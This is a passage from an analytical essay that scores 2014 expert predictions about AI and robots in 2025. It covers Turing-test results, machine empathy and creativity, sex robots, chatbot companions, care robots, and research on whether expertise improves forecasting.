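Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran two Turing tests, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Judges who can't tell the difference should pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it seemed more human than the real people did. The figure for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was 56%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More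 Human Than Real Humans*.

Both models were told to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture well. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36%. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that the judges weren't just guessing. Judges took ELIZA for the human only 23% of the time, Jones and Bergen report in the journal version of their study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

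Other researchers have got different results, and the time limit is one possible reason.

| Experiment | Time limit | Model | Judges who identified the human correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, original | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, follow-up | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | None | GPT-4-Turbo | 97% (36 of 37) |
| Segersven and Henttonen | None | ChatGPT 5.2 | 47% (17 of 36, with 3 undecided) |

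In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and let judges take as long as they liked. GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one judge. They argue that machines succeeded in earlier tests because the games were short. The 15-minute follow-up gives this some support, since judges did better in it than in five-minute games. But GPT-4-Turbo was more than a year older than GPT-4.5, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the time limit and how much from the model.

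A Finnish experiment suggests that the model mattered a lot. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT to struggle in Finnish, because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language and there is much less Finnish than English to train on. Yet judges did no better than chance at telling it from a person, even in games with no time limit that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The games took place in May 2026, but the model came out in December 2025, so the result reflects what was possible at the deadline. With only 36 games, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

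Judges who looked for slang and casual grammar did worse than chance, because the model was good at both. Questions about personal memories and feelings worked slightly better. People also struggle with longer texts. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Japanese readers correctly identified human writing only 31.5% of the time.

The judges in these experiments knew that one partner was a machine, while people in ordinary life usually aren't looking for one. Most chatbots are labelled, but people have trouble recognising those that aren't. In April 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months, and the people arguing with them had generally not noticed. Donath's claim earns two points.

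Donath added that people would have "ceased to care in many cases", which is too vague to score. As a claim about people in general, it looks doubtful. In a Pew survey published in September 2025, 76% of Americans said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text.

### Empathy and creativity

Many who voted "no" on jobs thought some abilities would remain uniquely human. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, told the Pew Research Center that an app could dial your mother's number and send her flowers, but "can't do that most human of all things: emotionally connect with her".

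A forecast about machine empathy could be a claim about what machines produce or about what people feel. Machines were producing sympathetic words well before the 2025 deadline. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from a public forum and had health professionals compare doctors' replies with ChatGPT's, without telling them which was which. The professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against under 5% of the doctors'. The study shows that software can write a comforting message, but the doctors were volunteers typing short answers in their spare time, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT is kinder than a doctor in a consulting room.

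How people feel about a supportive message depends partly on who they think wrote it. Matan Rubin and colleagues reported nine experiments in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants, in which AI wrote supportive replies to people's experiences. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when told that a person had written them. A machine's reply, however well worded, can't show that somebody spent time and effort on you, as a person's sympathy does.

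The claim scores zero if Rutledge meant that people would not feel any bond with software, because many did. It scores two points if the point was that an app can't love your mother on your behalf, which would be true however much the technology improved. Rutledge also listed "thinking, creativity, synthesizing, problem-solving, and innovating" among the things machines couldn't do. That part is easier to grade and scores zero, because in July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved problems well enough to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

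An anonymous respondent expected creative work to remain "the domain of human thought for the time being", having seen "no indication that machines could produce an award-winning screenplay". No machine-written screenplay had won a major award by the end of 2025, so the respondent was right about the prize. But prizes depend on rules as well as on the quality of the writing. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike says AI can't be credited as a writer. In 2024 a London cinema cancelled a film's premiere after customers complained that ChatGPT had written the script.

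The broader claim about the arts was wrong. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that non-expert readers could not tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets, and on average liked ChatGPT's better. The readers may have preferred ChatGPT's poems because these were easier to understand. Even so, machines had a part in creative work by then. The novelist Rie Qudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said about 5% of the winning novel came word for word from ChatGPT.

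### Sex robots

Stowe Boyd's prediction that robotic sex partners would be "a commonplace" fails the test of use by a wide margin. The test requires 10% of American adults, or about 27 million people, to have used one in the past year. *Robots to become new sex partners much sooner, experts warn* (Aluoch, 2025) repeats an estimate from Bedbible, a website about the adult industry, that companies sold 156 sex robots a day worldwide in 2024. At that rate, ten years of sales would come to about 570,000 robots, or one for every 470 American adults even if Americans had bought them all. Bedbible is a weak source, but its estimate would have to be far too low for the forecast to be right.

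The estimate is probably too high. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua gives the same number along with annual sales of $201 million, or about $3,500 per robot, which is closer to the price of a silicone doll than to that of a machine that moves.

Boyd did a little better on the test of presence. A few American and Chinese companies openly sold dolls with heads that could move and talk, though the bodies mostly stayed still, so a score of one point seems right. Boyd also predicted that the robots would cause "scorn and division". Confirming that would require a national survey with at least a quarter of adults on each side. Scheutz and Arnold's *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?* found that men and women disagreed about what such robots should be used for, but its survey was not a national sample, so the claim cannot be scored.

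Ian Pearson's forecast attracted far more ridicule than Boyd's. *Futurologist made wild sex robot prediction for 2025* (Burke, 2025) reports that social media users wished each other a "happy sex with robots year" on 1 January 2025. They were sharing an old headline in which *The Sun*, a British tabloid, said women would be having more sex with robots than men by 2025.

Pearson had not predicted that. The forecast came from a 2015 report that Bondara, a British sex-toy retailer, commissioned from him. Larson's *Of course we'll all be having sex with robots by 2050* noted that Bondara was also advertising its new internet-connected toys. Pearson wrote that some people would take up robot sex "as early as 2025", but that it had little chance of overtaking sex between humans until 2050. Guarino's *Futurologist* reported that he called robot sex "a small market today" and expected "a small market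 in 2025".

*The Sun* ran its version in 2016, and other outlets repeated it. Complex (2016) took the headline to mean that women would have more sex with robots than with men. According to a caption in Aluoch's August 2025 article, women want robot relationships more than men do, which is a different claim. Neither claim matches the market. Complex later cited Kate Devlin, an academic who studies sex robots, for the view that the industry was "by men for men".

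Pearson's claim about the size of the market earns two points, though it was an easy prediction. His later update did worse. In an interview for Know Your Meme's *Futurologist Who Predicted We'd Be 'Having Sex With Robots By 2025'* (2024), he said robot sex would "probably" start in 2025, once people began adapting household robots that fetch and carry. Hardly any households had such a robot by the deadline.

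Pearson also misjudged what would hold the technology back. In 2015 he told Guarino that sex robots mainly lacked emotional intelligence and conversation. By 2025 people could have the conversation on any phone, but the technology still lacked a suitable body.

### Chatbot companions

Many more people formed attachments to software without a body. Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in the spring of 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including practising conversations, emotional support, friendship and romance. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute surveyed about 3,000 American adults and reported in early 2025 that 19% had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner.

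These figures show how many people had tried companions, not how much they used them. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Some surveys also group companions with other chatbots. In October 2026 Common Sense Media reported that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, which would include children who only asked for help with schoolwork. Gallup's study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, reported in November 2026, better distinguished companionship from other uses. It found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

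Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, shows how quickly this business grew and how much harm it could do. It opened to the public in 2022, and within a year investors valued it at $1 billion. Parents then sued over the deaths of children who had used it, and in November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after the deadline, but the filing is better evidence of one company's legal troubles than of demand.

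Boyd named the wrong device, but there is a decent argument for giving partial credit for seeing the right need. Boyd foresaw that ordinary people would turn to machines for intimacy and that others would despise them for it, when most respondents were writing about cars and factories. A parent or politician who had taken the forecast seriously in 2014 would have been better prepared for 2025 than one who expected no change. If chatbots counted, the Wheatley Institute's 19% would come close to passing the test of use, although it includes people who tried a chatbot more than a year earlier.

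The argument against counting chatbots is stronger. Boyd's claim was about machines with bodies, and we would not think to count typing to a character on a phone if we didn't know what happened. The device was also the difficult part of the forecast. A robot costs thousands of dollars and needs motors, repairs and a private place to keep it, while a chatbot can be free and anyone with a phone can use it. Someone who invested in sex robots because of Boyd's forecast would have lost money, even if Boyd was right about loneliness or desire. The claim should stay at zero on the test of use, with a note about chatbot companions.

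### Isolation

In Pew Research Center's *Predictions for the State of AI and Robotics in 2025*, Vytautas Butrimas expected AI and robotics to bring "more social isolation and fewer human-to-human contacts". The American Time Use Survey shows that the time Americans spent socialising fell from around 40 minutes a day in 2014 to about 35 in 2024. The prediction of less contact earns two points, but the decline had begun long before the forecast, and anyone who extended the trend would have done as well. Viji Kannan and Peter Veazie found that time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 34 in 2019, before the pandemic or ChatGPT.

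Butrimas also blamed the machines, a claim that is much harder to check. In Gallup's study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but lonely people have more reason to try a companion. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and 40% of them try a companion, along with 25% of the other 800. Even if the companions have no effect on anyone, 80 of the 280 users (29%) will be lonely, compared with 120 of the 720 non-users (17%).

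Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person uses. In a 2025 paper, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that chatting with an AI companion for 15 minutes made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching videos. But this immediate effect doesn't mean that someone will be less lonely a month later.

Longer trials have been less encouraging. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned about 300 first-year students to spend two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely than the diary writers. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomised only the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation,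 and everyone used a chatbot, so the study couldn't compare users with non-users. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as Gallup's.

These trials give no good evidence that chatbots had made people in general more isolated by 2025, and some evidence that chatbots are a poor substitute for meeting people. The second part of Butrimas's forecast cannot be scored. The airport passengers he gave as an example were already absorbed in their devices in 2013, when hardly any of them could have been talking to an AI companion.

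Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that most Americans who took a side expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. That expectation is also a forecast that still needs to be checked.

### Robots that care for people

Jonathan Grudin told the Pew Research Center that robots would do more to help elderly and infirm people, because the work was manageable and more people needed help. David Clark agreed, but thought the robots might be devices built for particular spaces rather than humanoids. Valerie Bock of the online training company Q2 Learning predicted that people would "attempt, and then give up on, machines as caregivers".

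Japan is the best place to test these forecasts. It has one of the oldest populations in the world and too few care workers, and its government had spent more than $300 million developing care robots by 2018. Even so, only about 10% of the more than 9,000 care providers in one survey had introduced any care robot by 2019. Nursing homes used them more than home-visit services did. A government survey found that by 2022 about 30% of residential facilities had monitoring devices and about 10% had machines that help lift residents.

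The monitoring devices are mostly sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. The Japanese government counts them as care robots, but many people wouldn't. They fit Clark's description of specialised devices very well, so his forecast earns two points. Grudin's also earns two, since it required only that there be more robots than in 2013. Bob Briscoe told Elon University that robots and AI would be "significant in 2025, particularly in caring for the elderly". His forecast earns one point, which is generous because they were still unusual in elderly care in Britain, his own country.

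The anthropologist James Wright saw what Bock had in mind when he studied a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots. Staff had to wheel Hug, a lifting machine, from room to room, which took time they would rather have spent with residents, and they stopped using it within days. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements to get residents to join in. Paro, a furry robot seal, was more popular, though staff found it hard to manage one resident's strong attachment to it. Wright concluded that the robots created more work than they saved.

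One care home can't represent a country, and a larger study was more favourable. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. They found that homes with robots employed more care workers, many of them on flexible contracts, and had less trouble keeping staff. We would expect this if the robots helped carers rather than replacing them.

To test how much the robot itself contributes, Wendy Moyle and colleagues divided 415 Australian nursing-home residents with dementia into three groups. One group had a working Paro, another had a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and the third had usual care. Residents paid more attention to the working seal than to the switched-off one, but the two had similar effects on most other measures. A good soft toy may provide much of the benefit for far less money.

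Bock's forecast gets one point. Some care homes that tried machines as caregivers gave up on them, but others kept Paro, a robotic seal. New York State was still giving lonely older people a talking tabletop robot called ElliQ in 2025. The forecast was right that nothing would replace the human touch "any time soon". Barry Chudakov predicted that robots and furry companions would be as common as sticking plasters in hospitals and elder care, and his forecast scores zero.

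Daren Brabham, who taught communication at the University of Southern California, predicted that by 2025 "robot-doc-in-a-box pods" would draw blood, take blood pressure and meet a significant share of the healthcare needs of rural and poor Americans. The American company Forward tried almost exactly this. In November 2023 it announced $100 million in new funding for unstaffed medical booths in shopping centres and offices, for customers who could pay $99 a month. It installed only a handful, had trouble getting the automatic blood tests to work, and closed a year later.

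## Which experts and which kinds of claims did better

Engineers and computer scientists have the best average grades in the Pew and Elon canvassing, but that doesn't prove they were better forecasters. Respondents chose what to predict, and some made much easier predictions than others. David Clark expected specialised devices to help care for elderly people, while Stowe Boyd expected machines to take over pizza delivery. Clark got two points and Boyd none, but Boyd's prediction required far more change in 12 years.

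One way to allow for difficulty is to subtract the score that a baseline, such as a forecast of no change, would have earned on the same claim. For self-driving cars, a no-change forecast would have been right that they were rare in 2025 but wrong about whether they existed. Rebecca Lieb, Jason Hong and Tomlinson each got two points for their forecasts about these cars, but their scores differ after the subtraction. Lieb, who thought the cars would hardly be widespread, gains nothing because the no-change forecast would also have got two points. Hong, who also foresaw early commercial use in niches, gains one point over the baseline. Tomlinson, who expected the cars to arrive well before 2025, gains two, and Nigel Cameron, who expected them to be the default, loses two.

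### Scores by background

Twenty-eight people who signed their answers made 37 claims that each have one clear grade. The table leaves out the yes-or-no votes on jobs and any claim whose grade depends on how it is read, such as Vint Cerf's on self-driving cars. Each person's score is the average grade of their claims, so Hal Varian's three claims count as one score.

| Background | Who | Claims | Average score per person, out of 2 |
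|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and computer scientists | Briscoe, Cerf, Clark, Epstein, Grudin, Hong, Kristensson, Schulzrinne, Templeton, Tomlinson | 12 | 1.5 |
| Futurists, analysts and consultants | Stowe Boyd, Cameron, Chudakov, Joyce, Lieb, Saffo | 7 | 1.0 |
| Social scientists and media scholars | danah boyd, Donath, Johns, Rutledge | 5 | 0.75 |
| Economists | Varian | 3 | 0.33 |
| Others | Bock, Butrimas, Hapgood, Howard, Osswald, Schrader, Searls | 10 | 0.95 |

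The row for economists covers only Varian. Thomas Haigh, the historian of computing, is not included because he made a long-term argument but no separate claim about 2025.

The engineers average half a point more than the futurists and analysts. With so few people, the standard error of that difference is also about half a point, so luck could easily explain it. The grouping is debatable too. William Schrader co-founded an internet provider, and counting him as an engineer would lower the engineers' average to about 1.4. The gap also nearly disappears when people from different backgrounds write about the same thing. Four engineers average 1.5 points on how soon and how widely self-driving cars would spread, and Lieb, Cameron and Doc Searls average 1.3.

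Working on a technology did not guarantee a good forecast. Brad Templeton, who had advised Google's self-driving car project, expected the cars to be common in many cities by 2025.

The 37 claims are also not a fair sample. Pew picked its quotations to illustrate themes, graders prefer clear or memorable claims, and nobody can assign the anonymous respondents to a row in the table.

The Pew Research Center appears never to have published the jobs vote by profession. Its report gives the 48–52 split only for all 1,896 respondents. A researcher could get a partial breakdown by counting the votes Elon University printed beside signed answers, though respondents who signed may think differently from those who didn't.

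### What economists said in 2014

While Pew was analysing its answers, the Initiative on Global Markets at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business polled a panel of leading academic economists about automation. An archived copy of the poll is dated 25 February 2014 (Initiative on Global Markets, 2014). The economists responded to two statements and rated their confidence in each response from 1 to 10. The first was "Advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States." The second called information technology and automation "a central reason why median wages have been stagnant" over the previous decade.

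The Clark Center's *Robots* lists every vote, which gives these totals for the 45 panel members:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No opinion or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation has not reduced employment | 34 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Automation and IT are a central reason for stagnant wages | 15 | 13 | 9 | 8 |

Of the 38 economists who took a position or called themselves uncertain, 89% agreed that automation had not reduced employment. Nancy Stokey of Chicago said that if automation had been reducing employment for two centuries, almost no one would still be working. Several others limited their agreement to the long run. David Autor strongly agreed but added that the answer was "temporarily yes", and Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed with a confidence of only 1.

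The economists behind that 89% were describing the past, so comparing it with the 52% of Pew respondents who voted "no" doesn't show that economists were wiser than technologists. Someone could agree with the economists' statement and still expect the next 12 years to be different, as many of Pew's "yes" voters did. The Washington Examiner's *Economists* opened its report of the poll with "Robots aren't coming for our jobs", a forecast that nobody on the panel had been asked to make. It added that robots were "probably lowering our wages", though only a third of the panel had agreed with the statement about wages.

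The panel did look ahead in September 2017. According to the Economic Society of Australia's *National Economic Panel*, which later adapted the questions, it considered whether robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially if labour market institutions and job training stayed the same. Three MIT economists gave different answers in the votes listed by the Clark Center. Autor disagreed, Abhijit Banerjee strongly agreed, and Daron Acemoglu was uncertain. Acemoglu had agreed with the 2014 statement with a confidence of 9, but now pointed to recent research showing that industrial robots had reduced employment.

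Three colleagues in one economics department gave three different answers, which is a good reason not to treat "economists" as a single forecaster. We can't say which of them was right, because the statement had no date and applied only if policy stayed the same.

### Does expertise help?

Larger studies can test whether knowing a subject improves forecasts of it. The best known is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005 after almost 20 years of collecting forecasts. According to Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth, and participants divided ten points among them according to how likely they thought each was.

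Sources differ on the size of the study. Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) gives about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions. The smaller figure probably counts questions and the larger one outcomes, since three outcomes per question would make 84,000.

Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Experts' style of thinking mattered, while their qualifications and political views made little difference. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called things "certain" or "impossible". Those he called foxes drew on many sources, changed direction in mid-argument and were happy to say "maybe". Foxes had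 modest but real skill, and hedgehogs did worse than chance.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts in the 2005 study struggled to outperform well-informed people from other fields but did better than chance. They therefore reject the famous reading of these results as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The study also didn't test forecasts far beyond five years, so it couldn't show that longer-range forecasts were useless.

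Tetlock and colleagues then checked some longer-range forecasts from the same project, whose outcomes were known by 2022. In 1988 and 1997, participants had estimated the probability that certain countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions would break away.

| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
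|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Lower scores are better, so specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons and none on borders. Over the longer periods, the nuclear specialists even beat a baseline that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known beforehand. They also exaggerated the nuclear danger less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger they studied.

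The study was small. The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. They worked quickly and could give probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The specialists' advantage also depended on how history turned out. It would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. The study is still useful for judging a 12-year forecast about AI, because it shows that expertise can help people predict one subject that far ahead but not a related one.

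Social scientists have done less well on social change. In 2023 Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported two tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams of researchers, forecasting measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and prejudice month by month for up to a year. On average the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of about 800 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the topic they were forecasting, used simple models and started from past data. Another 2023 study, led by Cendri Hutcherson, found that psychologists were no better than ordinary Americans at judging how the pandemic would change society. Given these results, we shouldn't expect much from engineers who predicted inequality or loneliness 12 years ahead, since they were working outside their field and over a much longer period.

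Forecasts about AI itself have been harder to test. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, some from the 1950s, of when AI would match human intelligence. They concluded that experts' dates varied widely and looked much like those of non-experts. Most of the dates had not yet arrived, so the study mainly compared the groups' predictions with each other, not with what happened. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the comparison contained a calculation error and that correcting it made the groups look less alike. The study is therefore better evidence that experts disagree than that their predictions match those of non-experts.

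### AI specialists and superforecasters

More recent forecasts about AI have definite outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

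Overall, the superforecasters and the specialists were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat the simple baselines of assuming no change or extending the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no better than extending the trend.

On AI the two groups came apart. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened.

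| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. The specialists may have known more about AI, or at least were less surprised by it.

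The climate questions suggest another explanation. Specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Similar optimism about machines may explain why some technologists in the Pew canvassing were right about conversation and wrong about cars.

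Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that first-year progress was so fast that the results fell at the far edge of what forecasters had thought possible. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers then adjusted, but superforecasters kept expecting too little progress. Quick feedback seems to have helped the people who knew the field. The Pew respondents got no such feedback, because nobody scored their answers along the way.

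Superforecasters are sometimes less cautious than specialists. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median specialist 2030. In the same panel a year earlier, the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. That finding is about beliefs, not accuracy, but it is another reason to doubt that the gaps by background in the table mean much.

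*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the most favourable account of technology executives. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace, AI researchers had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had only slightly overestimated it. What the leaders promised within six months had typically taken six to 18 months. Todd was partly assessing his own views, and the period was unusually good for optimists. The executives in the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey, who expected driverless cars to be 10% of all cars in the United States, would look much worse by the same method.

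The people who forecast best over a few years may not be the best guides to the next few decades. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so neither optimists nor pessimists about AI can claim that the better forecasters agreed with them.

### Capability, adoption and effect

The kind of claim might be a better guide to accuracy than the forecaster's profession. Including six anonymous claims from the canvassing, 43 claims have clear grades.

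| Kind of claim | Claims | Average score per claim, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what machines can do | 5 | 1.2 |
| Adoption: how widely people use or accept them | 24 | 1.0 |
| Effect: what happens to people or the economy | 14 | 1.0 |

Capability claims did slightly better than effect claims, but there were only five of them, so one different grade would move their average by up to 0.4. The comparison also unfairly favors effect claims, because it leaves out many of the hardest ones, such as Oscar Gandy's about the cause of inequality, which cannot be scored.

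A survey in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025 allows a better comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed their answers. Like Pew's respondents, the respondents were self-selected, and they found the survey mostly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Latest figure when the survey ran | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
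|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer security contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
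| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The first five rows are about capability, and the median forecast was nearly exact on two of them. It was much further off on revenue, a measure of adoption, and on public concern, an effect. The median forecast was half the actual revenue and three times the actual level of concern.

Epoch AI's explanation is that forecasters have good data on benchmarks, so they can extend a trend, but little data on real-world impact. The revenue question shows how much the data matter, because the survey's starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was already out of date. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the true total gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the result but still far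 too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

The 2022 tournament shows that capability forecasts aren't reliably good. Its forecasters were looking two or three years ahead, just before language models improved dramatically, while those in Epoch AI's review were looking one year ahead and could already see a steep trend. The 2025 forecasters also did no better than guessing 50% each time on whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings of its own models. They gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases that all happened, for a Brier score of 0.26.

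Todd notes that most recent forecasters, himself included, correctly predicted no big change in employment or economic output by 2026, even though they underestimated what AI could do. A 2014 respondent who expected weak AI would likewise have been right about jobs, while one who expected powerful AI could easily have predicted mass unemployment.

### Software and physical machines

Studies of older forecasts suggest that computing is easier to predict than other technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that fewer than half came true in time, but about 80% of those in computers and communications did. According to the paper's abstract on the Bell Labs website, a panel of technologists and futurists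 rated the forecasts, so some of the raters were judging work from their own field.

A success rate below 50% is poor for things that Kahn and Wiener called "very likely", which most readers would take to mean at least 80%. Only their computing forecasts came true often enough to justify the phrase. This is probably because computers kept getting cheaper and faster for decades, so a forecaster just had to work out what people would do with cheaper, faster computers.

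Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found a similar pattern in a larger collection. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though they couldn't explain why from their data. They grouped computers and robots together, so we can't tell from their result whether software is easier to predict than machines that move.

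The canvassing doesn't support a simple rule either. Its 12 graded claims about software average 0.9 points, and its 21 claims about physical machines average 1.1. Kahn and Wiener's list was of inventions, but many of the canvassing's software claims were about replacing people. Judith Donath, for example, expected machines to do almost all customer service, which required more than getting software to work.

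Grades also cover only what someone predicted, so a list of reasonable predictions can score well and still leave out the most important events of the period. The canvassing's biggest failure on software was that it included almost nothing like today's language models, but this lowers nobody's grade. Gardner and Tetlock give a similar example from *The Economist*'s forecasts for 2011, which mentioned neither the Arab uprisings nor the Japanese tsunami.

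### How far and how soon

Claims that a machine would take over an activity or become common were the clearest failures. All ten graded claims of this type scored zero, including Boyd's on pizza and X-rays, Cameron's on cars as "the default", Barry Chudakov's on robots as common as sticking plasters, and Varian's on using devices mainly by voice.

By contrast, the ten claims that machines would arrive, spread a little or stay uncommon average 1.8 points. They include Searls's prediction of a few isolated places, Clark's of care devices and Mary Joyce's of better telephone agents. This difference is much larger than the one between engineers and futurists, but the claims were sorted after their grades were known, and a grader who does that can find patterns almost anywhere. A fair test would be to sort the answers by wording alone before grading them.

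Modest claims are also easier to get right. The no-change baseline would have scored full marks on all ten sweeping claims, so respondents who merely denied them showed no special insight. The more impressive forecasters, such as Hong and Per Ola Kristensson, predicted both that something new would appear and that it would remain unusual.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to predict events too late as too early. Of the nine forecast features they examined, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference to accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes related work that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, did for the US Defense Department. Forecasts based on measured trends did better on timing than those based on opinion. The Pew answers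 were nearly all opinion, so their dates deserve less trust than their general direction.

Within each subject, the errors in timing mostly ran in one direction. People writing in 2013 mostly expected driverless cars too soon, and people writing a decade later mostly expected progress in language and mathematics too late. Averaging the two errors would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were on either subject.

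These older studies also have limits. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, by Luke Muehlhauser, concludes that past forecasts of ten years or more teach us little, because most were imprecise, hard to check or given without a confidence level. Even numerical forecasts can be hard to score. Coefficient Giving, which hosts the essay, quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 or 6.2 billion, so whether the forecast was excellent or a failure depends on whether it had to be within 5% or exact.

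### One occupation or the whole economy

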